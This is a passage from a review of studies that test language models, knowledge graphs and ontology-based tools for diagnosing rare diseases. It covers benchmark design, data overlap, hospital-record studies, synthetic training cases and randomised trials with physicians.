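On the published cases, the graph nearly doubled the model's score from findings alone, raising it well above Exomiser's 27.0%. On the hospital patients' notes, it added 2 points, or three patients. In a separate test on 110 records covering only 12 neurological and metabolic diseases, it added 10.9 points, or 12 patients. These gains differ enough that the graph's effect on real notes is uncertain.

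The gains with gene variants are large on both sets. In these tests, though, the model received variants that someone had already picked out as the likely cause, so it did not have to do the harder job of picking one variant out of thousands. Much of the remaining work is to look up which disease a fault in that gene produces, which OMIM and ClinVar list. The variants probably help most with diseases that a model has hardly read about.

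Yang and colleagues did not compare the graph with the same facts as plain text or with a shuffled graph, but they did measure how much fine-tuning helped without a graph. On average, the two fine-tuning stages together raised the accuracy of the models they tried by 21.3 points on notes from the hospitals that supplied the training data, 17.5 on notes from other hospitals, and 8.3 on RareBench. The gain may shrink partly because the model learns how hospital notes are written, which doesn't help with RareBench's lists of findings.

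### GraphRareBench

Guo and colleagues built GraphRareBench with the gene-based split described earlier, so the causal genes of the test diseases do not appear in the training data. The benchmark has 1,892 training cases, 236 tuning cases and 237 test cases.

Software builds one case per disease by taking two to four findings from the disease's entry and replacing nearly all of them with the HPO term one level broader, so "focal-onset seizure" would become "seizure". The system then ranks a fixed list of candidates, typically 69, including about five look-alikes that share findings, a disease family or a gene with the correct disease. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across cases of 1 divided by the correct disease's rank.

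| Method | Trained on the benchmark | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 0.070 |
| Shuffled disease profiles | No | 0.077 |
| Simple HPO similarity | No | 0.170 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with evidence cards | No | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 0.247 |
| Exomiser | No | 0.322 |
| LIRICAL | No | 0.502 |
| Linear ranker | Yes | 0.640 |
| Best nonlinear ranker | Yes | 0.740 |

LIRICAL, which was not trained on the benchmark, did twice as well as the language model. The best trained ranker did better still, with a 95% interval of 0.697 to 0.782, compared with 0.451 to 0.552 for LIRICAL. The trained rankers use 21 numbers that software computes from the graph for each candidate. No test disease shares a causal gene with a training disease, so the rankers must have learned a general way of weighing graph evidence, which is what a structured prior should make possible for unseen types.

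The shuffled graph is a weaker control than it looks. For that row, the team gave each disease another disease's findings and ranked the candidates without any training, so the fair comparison is with an untrained method such as HPO similarity, which scored 0.170. Nobody reran the 0.740 ranker on a shuffled graph. Guo and colleagues did remove some of that ranker's inputs after training. With only the inputs that don't depend on the patient, such as how well connected a disease is, its MRR fell to 0.024, below random order, so it evidently doesn't get its score by favouring well-documented diseases.

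Giving the language model evidence cards, which summarize the graph's evidence for each candidate disease, did not significantly change its MRR (−0.028, 95% interval −0.069 to 0.012). The cards did help it rank the right disease above look-alikes, which it did 77.2% of the time with the cards and 68.6% without them. The linear ranker, which only adds up weighted numbers from the graph, reached an MRR of 0.640, so the graph contained far more usable evidence than the model got from its cards. The cards may have left some of that evidence out, and the result comes from one run of one model with one card format.

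In another test, two agents could look up evidence before ranking a list that contained only the right disease and its look-alikes. One agent retrieved evidence linking the right disease to the patient in 94% of cases and had an MRR of 0.718. The other did so in 38% of cases and had an MRR of 0.746, a difference within the margin of error. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because a random ordering of six candidates gives an MRR of about 0.41. The test also had no agent without tools, so it can't show whether looking up evidence helped.

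### When cases and evidence share a source

A more basic problem with GraphRareBench is that its cases come from the same ontology entries that the tools and rankers consult, so matching a patient to an entry partly reverses the process that generated the case. Real patients lack some findings in their disease's entry and have others that no curator recorded. GraphRareBench cases can't differ from their entries in either way, apart from a small loss of precision when a finding is moved one step up the hierarchy. A score of 0.740 is therefore good evidence that a ranker can read the graph, but much weaker evidence that it could diagnose patients.

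Other benchmarks share the problem to different degrees. DeepRare's DDD "cases" are database entries linking genes to the diseases they cause, not records of individual patients. Reese and colleagues used published cases of real people, but these come from the collection mentioned earlier whose curators also wrote much of the knowledge base.

Three comparisons suggest that the overlap matters a lot. PubCaseFinder, which searches published case reports, ranked the right disease first in 40.0% of the MME cases and 37.8% of the LIRICAL cases, both of which come from published articles. It did so in only 1.1% of the MIMIC-IV-Rare cases, which come from hospital notes. PhenoBrain's score fell from 38.9% on the database entries to 8.1% on the hospital notes. Hospital notes are harder for every system, but DeepSeek-V3 kept more than two fifths of its score, while PhenoBrain kept only about one fifth.

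Yang and colleagues come closest to directly measuring how much accuracy rises when a diagnostic tool is given only findings listed for the correct disease. They extracted HPO terms automatically from 4,306 hospital records and gave them to Exomiser, which ranked the right disease first in 5.7% of cases. Then they kept only the terms that also appear in the HPO entry for the patient's confirmed diagnosis. For patients with two to four such terms, the share with the right disease in Exomiser's top five rose from 13.4% to 36.9%. Clinicians could not apply this filter because it requires knowing the diagnosis, but a benchmark that takes its findings from the disease's own entry applies it implicitly.

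Exomiser can still work well on real patients when experts record the findings carefully and DNA data are available. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 4,877 patients in Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, in which Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 82.6%. All of those patients had a confirmed genetic diagnosis, so the figure excludes unsolved cases.

Test cases can overlap with a language model's pretraining data, and an agent that searches the web can also find the published case at test time. Zhao and colleagues removed exact duplicates from DeepRare's case bank, but the system still searches PubMed, which may contain the article a test case came from.

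Lists of findings also leave out information. On Yang and colleagues' hospital records, RareSeek-R1 scored 68.4% with the full text and 19.2% with only the extracted HPO terms. Imaging results, treatments and laboratory tests often have no HPO equivalent. Some notes also include genetic results that nearly give the diagnosis, so the full-text score may overstate what the model could do earlier, when doctors are still looking for an answer. The model scored 47.5% with the chief complaint alone, usually a line or two, which suggests that some of these patients arrived with a diagnosis already suspected.

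### How far scores vary with the cases

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 39,529 cases. The average recall@1 was 43.3%, but individual results ranged from 19.3% for Llama 3.3 on the hospital cases of MIMIC-RD to 82.0% for an agent system on 100 RareBench cases. Chance accounts for less than 1% of this variation, so the average doesn't predict how a particular system would perform.

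The choice of benchmark made a bigger difference than adding outside knowledge. Scores averaged 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the repository that Reese and colleagues used. Systems with retrieval, agents or further training averaged 52.5%, against 35.4% for plain language models. This second gap includes the effects of everything developers add, not just structured knowledge, and the two groups weren't tested on the same cases. In the four studies that compared a system with its own baseline on one benchmark, the gain ranged from 4.5 to 36 points.

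Rarity explains part of the difference between benchmarks. About 53% of the Phenopacket Store's diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29% of RareBench's. But Nguyen and colleagues could find a prevalence for only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions*, which used a later version of the repository, found a documented prevalence for only 372 of 780 diseases.

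Another collection, MAC Medline, has nearly the same share of such diseases as RareBench, yet plain language models scored 16–20% on it and 32–46% on RareBench. MAC Medline has one case per disease, from reports published after 2022, while parts of RareBench have several cases per disease. Recent reports are less likely to be in a model's pretraining data, so familiarity may affect scores as much as rarity does.

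Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias, 18 of them because test cases might have leaked into a model's training data. None of the studies followed new patients forward in time.

One study in the meta-analysis evaluated MINT, a small Llama model fine-tuned for diagnosis, separately on diseases it had trained on and diseases it had not. Its recall@1 was 47.6% on the diseases it had trained on and 7.0% on the unseen ones. A baseline that retrieved outside information scored 13.8% on the unseen diseases.

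## Studies on hospital records and with physicians

A hospital record is longer and less tidy than the prepared lists of findings in most benchmarks. It covers the patient's other illnesses as well as the rare one, uses abbreviations, and often leaves out the doctor's reasoning. Researchers also have to work out which patients have a rare disease before they can test a model on these records.

### Finding the patients

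Billing codes are the easiest way to search hospital records, but most rare diseases don't have their own code. Berger, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-principle in rare disease education*, looked up 454 of the less rare ones in the German edition of ICD-10. They found a specific code for 49% of the diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000, but for only 26% of those that affect 1 to 9 in 100,000. Most of Orphanet's diseases are rarer still, so a test set built from codes probably leaves out the rarest types most often.

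Codes can also select the wrong patients. *Impact of single and combined rare diseases on adult inpatient outcomes* started from a public list that matches rare diseases to ICD-10 codes. The listed code that appeared most often among the hospital's patients was E11.9. The list matched it to a rare inherited form of diabetes, but it means type 2 diabetes without complications.

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore searched the text of the notes. They took 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and ran RDMA, a language-model program that looks for mentions of rare diseases, checks them and matches them to Orphanet entries. It flagged 223 patients. Four medical students judged each mention in context, and the team kept those that at least three accepted. This left 145 patients with 120 different diseases.

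The human check matters because abbreviations can mislead software. Wu, Sun and Cross (2025), in *RDMA*, describe older labels that recorded "NPH" as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a brain disorder, in notes where it meant a type of insulin. Working alone, RDMA also missed cases, finding 62% of the mentions that experts had marked in 117 older notes. Eiz AlDin and colleagues ran it twice to catch more, but they probably still missed some patients. Notes also mention only diseases that a doctor has already considered.

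### What the models did with MIMIC-RD

RDMA also turned each patient's notes into HPO terms, about 128 per patient, compared with medians between 9 and 17.5 in four public collections of rare-disease cases. Five open language models each received the terms, without the notes, and listed the ten most likely rare diseases. The table gives the percentage of the patients' rare diseases that each model found.

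| Model | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0 | 33.3 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Mixtral | 6.8 | 22.6 |

The gap between the top two models is only four diseases out of 192. OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on medical text, did about half as well as the general Llama 3.3. Medical training therefore doesn't guarantee better diagnosis, although OpenBioLLM's base model was also older.

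The models did better when a patient's findings closely matched the disease's Orphanet profile. When the models failed, the patient still usually had at least one finding from the profile, and Eiz AlDin and colleagues conclude that the models had the relevant information but ranked the diseases badly. One match among 128 terms is weak support for that conclusion. Many of these patients may have been in hospital for another illness, in which case most of their terms describe that illness.

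The study shows that plain language models do poorly on long, automatically coded lists. It provides little evidence about structured knowledge because it included no ontology-based tool and no model with access to a graph. All five models are also well behind current ones.

### PhenoBrain against specialists

PhenoBrain, one of the tools that DeepRare consults, is built on the ontology. Software extracts HPO terms from a record, four methods compare them with the entries for 9,260 rare diseases, and an ensemble combines the rankings. Two of the methods are trained classifiers. Nobody has patient records for most of these diseases, so the developers treated each disease's entry as a single training case and made more cases by removing, generalising or adding findings.

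*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* tested the whole pipeline, PhenoBrain, on 988 records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. PhenoBrain ranked the right disease first in 31.5% of them and in the top three in 46.8%, about the same as on public cases. But Zhao and colleagues found that it performed far worse on American hospital notes. The Beijing patients came from a national rare-disease registry, so their records may focus more on the rare disease than ordinary notes do.

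The study also compared PhenoBrain with 50 specialists and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 75 cases from five departments. The table gives percentages.

| | Right disease first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| PhenoBrain, choosing among the department's diseases | 49.3 | 61.3 |
| PhenoBrain, choosing among all 9,260 | 45.3 | 58.7 |
| Specialists | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| Specialists with outside assistance | 44.7 | 51.1 |
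| GPT-4 reading the record | 37.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4 reading HPO terms | 37.3 | 58.7 |

With the full list of diseases, PhenoBrain ranked the correct disease first as often as the assisted specialists did, and placed it in the top three for about six more patients. The specialists named fewer than three diseases per case on average, which favours the program on the top-three measure.

Clinicians also did part of PhenoBrain's work in this test by extracting the HPO terms by hand. The 16 diseases were chosen from those with at least five cases at the hospital, so they were rare diseases but not rare types in the sense used here. The study reports a top-three figure of 76.8% for doctors and PhenoBrain together, but the researchers got it by merging the two lists afterwards, without any doctor seeing PhenoBrain's suggestions.

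The most useful results for structured knowledge come from changing the entries themselves. The developers merged OMIM, Orphanet and a Chinese compendium of 144 rare diseases. For methylmalonic acidaemia, a metabolic disorder, the three sources listed 26, 24 and 46 findings, and the merged entry had 72. On 24 patients with this disease, every method did better with the merged entries than with OMIM's or Orphanet's alone. In theory, filling in entries without changing the method should produce this gain.

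The merged knowledge base still has large gaps. For 441 diseases, the list of findings is identical to another disease's, so no method that relies on these lists alone can tell those diseases apart. Nearly 2,000 diseases have fewer than five findings.

### RaDaR's synthetic cases

RaDaR, released in June 2026, is a language model with 32 billion parameters that reads free text. Its developers fine-tuned it on 49,170 published case descriptions and 104,666 synthetic ones that they wrote from Orphanet's entries.

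1. A program picks up to three findings that Orphanet lists as frequent in the disease, then adds others at random according to their listed frequency.
2. It replaces a few findings with broader HPO terms, swaps in some from similar diseases and sometimes drops part of the list, because real records are vague and incomplete too.
3. GPT-4o writes a case from the list without knowing the disease, which keeps it from falling back on the textbook picture.
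4. GPT-4o learns the diagnosis and corrects anything implausible.

DeepSeek-R1 then wrote out the reasoning from each case to its diagnosis. If it got the diagnosis wrong, the developers gave it the answer and had it try again.

RaDaR did better than every other open model in the comparison, including DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times as large. It led by 6.90 points on the rarest group of diseases. To find the source of such gains, the developers trained a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, on different mixtures of training data. Adding synthetic cases to the real ones helped most where real cases were scarcest. Accuracy rose by 7.31 points on diseases with no real training case and by 7.32 points on diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Real cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases in that second group, and adding synthetic cases raised the coverage to 32.84%.

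The 14-billion-parameter model reached 37.58% after training on real cases alone and 39.08% after training on synthetic cases alone, so synthetic cases can apparently replace published reports, at least in this quantity. Accuracy rose slowly as synthetic cases were added. Between one and 30 cases per disease, each doubling raised it by about 6% in relative terms, for example from 35% to 37%.

These gains fit the idea that structured knowledge helps most with unseen types. But the experiment didn't test cases that GPT-4o wrote from the disease's name alone, or from another disease's findings, so it can't separate the effect of Orphanet's content from the effect of more training text. Part of the gain may be general, because the model trained only on synthetic cases also improved on diseases that had no synthetic cases, since Orphanet has no findings for them. The method can't produce training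 cases without such findings, so nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training data.

### What a list of symptoms leaves out

In the RaDaR study, accuracy at one hospital was 66.92% with the full notes and 35.07% when the notes were reduced to coded symptoms. Yang and colleagues found an even larger drop with RareSeek-R1. A standard pipeline introduces structure by coding symptoms in this way, so the loss in accuracy can outweigh any gain from the ontology later.

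Some of the loss comes from extraction errors. On a set of case studies, about a third of the HPO terms that RDMA extracted were wrong, and it missed about a third of the right ones. Such errors can have a large effect on diagnosis. On 86 Beijing records, PhenoBrain's median rank for the right disease was 2 with terms that doctors had extracted, 3.5 with terms that its own software had extracted, and 10.5 with terms from a simple dictionary lookup.

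Correct terms can also be hard to pick out among the others in a record. Yang and colleagues studied patients with more than four findings from their disease's HPO entry, which should make diagnosis easy. Those findings made up only about 14% of the terms that software extracted from the patients' records. A common finding such as vomiting fits hundreds of diseases, so a tool that counts matches will find many diseases that fit the common terms.

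Other evidence can't go in the list at all. For example, a prescription for sildenafil suggests high blood pressure in the lungs, but HPO has no term for the prescription. Yang and colleagues reviewed the reasoning for RareSeek-R1's correct diagnoses and found that a median of 23.1% of the features it cited had no HPO equivalent. For Langerhans cell histiocytosis and two childhood cancers, the average was over 40%. Imaging findings and medical procedures made up about half of these features. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but removing the test results from the records also lowered RareSeek-R1's accuracy, from 68.4% to 52.3%.

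Some findings are only implied in a patient's record. A diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) requires damage to both upper and lower motor neurons, and HPO has a term for each. Doctors infer the damage from the physical examination and electrical tests, and the record may never use those terms. PhenoBrain didn't infer them and did badly on all five ALS patients. With both terms added, it would have ranked ALS first for one patient and in the top three for three.

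Coding therefore loses much less when an expert does it. In the PhenoBrain study, GPT-4 did slightly better with hand-coded terms than with the records, perhaps because clinicians had already done some of the interpretation. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (2026) argues that software should also do more of this interpretation, by picking out the findings that narrow the diagnosis.

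RaDaR's developers warn against reading their results as a case against ontology tools. On RareBench, which consists of curated symptom lists, the ontology tool LIRICAL ranked the right disease first more often than any other method they tested, including every language model. They suggest combining ontology tools with language models. DeepRare, which does this, did poorly on the hospital notes, but RaDaR's developers had to run it without one of its tools and with only part of its case bank.

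### Earlier diagnosis in past records

RaDaR's developers also tested it on the records of 113 patients from two Beijing hospitals, adding one visit at a time and stopping just before a doctor first suspected the disease. For 69 patients (61.06%), RaDaR suggested the right disease before the doctors did. The potential time saved was 1.87 months, about half the time between the first hospital visit and the first suspicion.

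One patient had had fatty overgrowth on the left side for 16 years, and DNA tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested a PIK3CA-related overgrowth disorder at the first visit, and the doctors first considered it at the fourth. The mutation that causes this disorder is present in only some of the body's cells, so blood tests often miss it. A biopsy of the affected tissue later supported the diagnosis.

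These months are potential, since nobody knows whether a doctor would have followed the suggestion. Every patient in the group turned out to have a rare disease, so the study can't show how often RaDaR's suggestions would have led to needless tests for people with common illnesses.

### The randomised trial

The developers ran a trial in January 2026 to find out whether doctors would use the suggestions. They randomised 84 physicians in paediatrics, internal medicine and neurology, of whom 76 completed the trial. Each received five real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, cut off before the diagnosis or the decisive test. The physicians first diagnosed the cases unaided, then went through them again with internet search. One group also had RaDaR, while the control group was not allowed to use any language model.

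| | Unaided | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search (40 physicians) | 11.50% | 28.00% |
| Internet search and RaDaR (36 physicians) | 13.33% | 49.44% |

The difference at the end was 21.44 points (95% interval 11.20 to 31.68), or about one more correct diagnosis in every five cases. Physicians in both groups took a little under four minutes per case. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

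The analysis left out the physicians who didn't finish. If the two groups started with 42 each, six dropped out of the RaDaR group and two out of the control group. If those six had scored only as well as the average control physician, the gain would still have been about 18 points, so the dropouts are unlikely to explain it.

In the same trial, physicians in the RaDaR group reported high confidence in 65.9% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1% in the control group. This is a risk because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one.

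This is good evidence that the assistance improves diagnosis on such cases, but it doesn't show how much the structured part of RaDaR's training contributed. No group used a version trained without the synthetic cases, and none used an ordinary language model, which might have produced much of the same gain. The developers also chose the 50 cases, all of them rare diseases. The physicians weren't treating live patients, so the trial can't show how the assistance would affect tests, referrals or treatment in a clinic where most patients have common conditions.

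Yang and colleagues had nine physicians read 110 cases, then reread them two weeks later with RareSeek-R1's output, including what the model had retrieved from its graph. Accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.5% for the junior physicians and from 57.6% to 67.0% for the senior ones. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model. In the RaDaR trial, the control group's score rose by 16.5 points on a second reading with internet search alone, about as much as the junior physicians gained with RareSeek-R1.

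A larger trial, *Artificial Intelligence for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, may settle some of this. According to its registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), it will include 150 physicians at 13 Chinese hospitals, many outside the largest cities. Each physician will work both with and without a rare-disease model, which the entry doesn't name. This trial too uses prepared cases and a control condition without generative AI. The main measure is whether the correct disease is among the physician's top three diagnoses. A co-author of the RaDaR study leads the trial. Data collection for the main measure was due to end in December 2026, and the whole study in June 2027.
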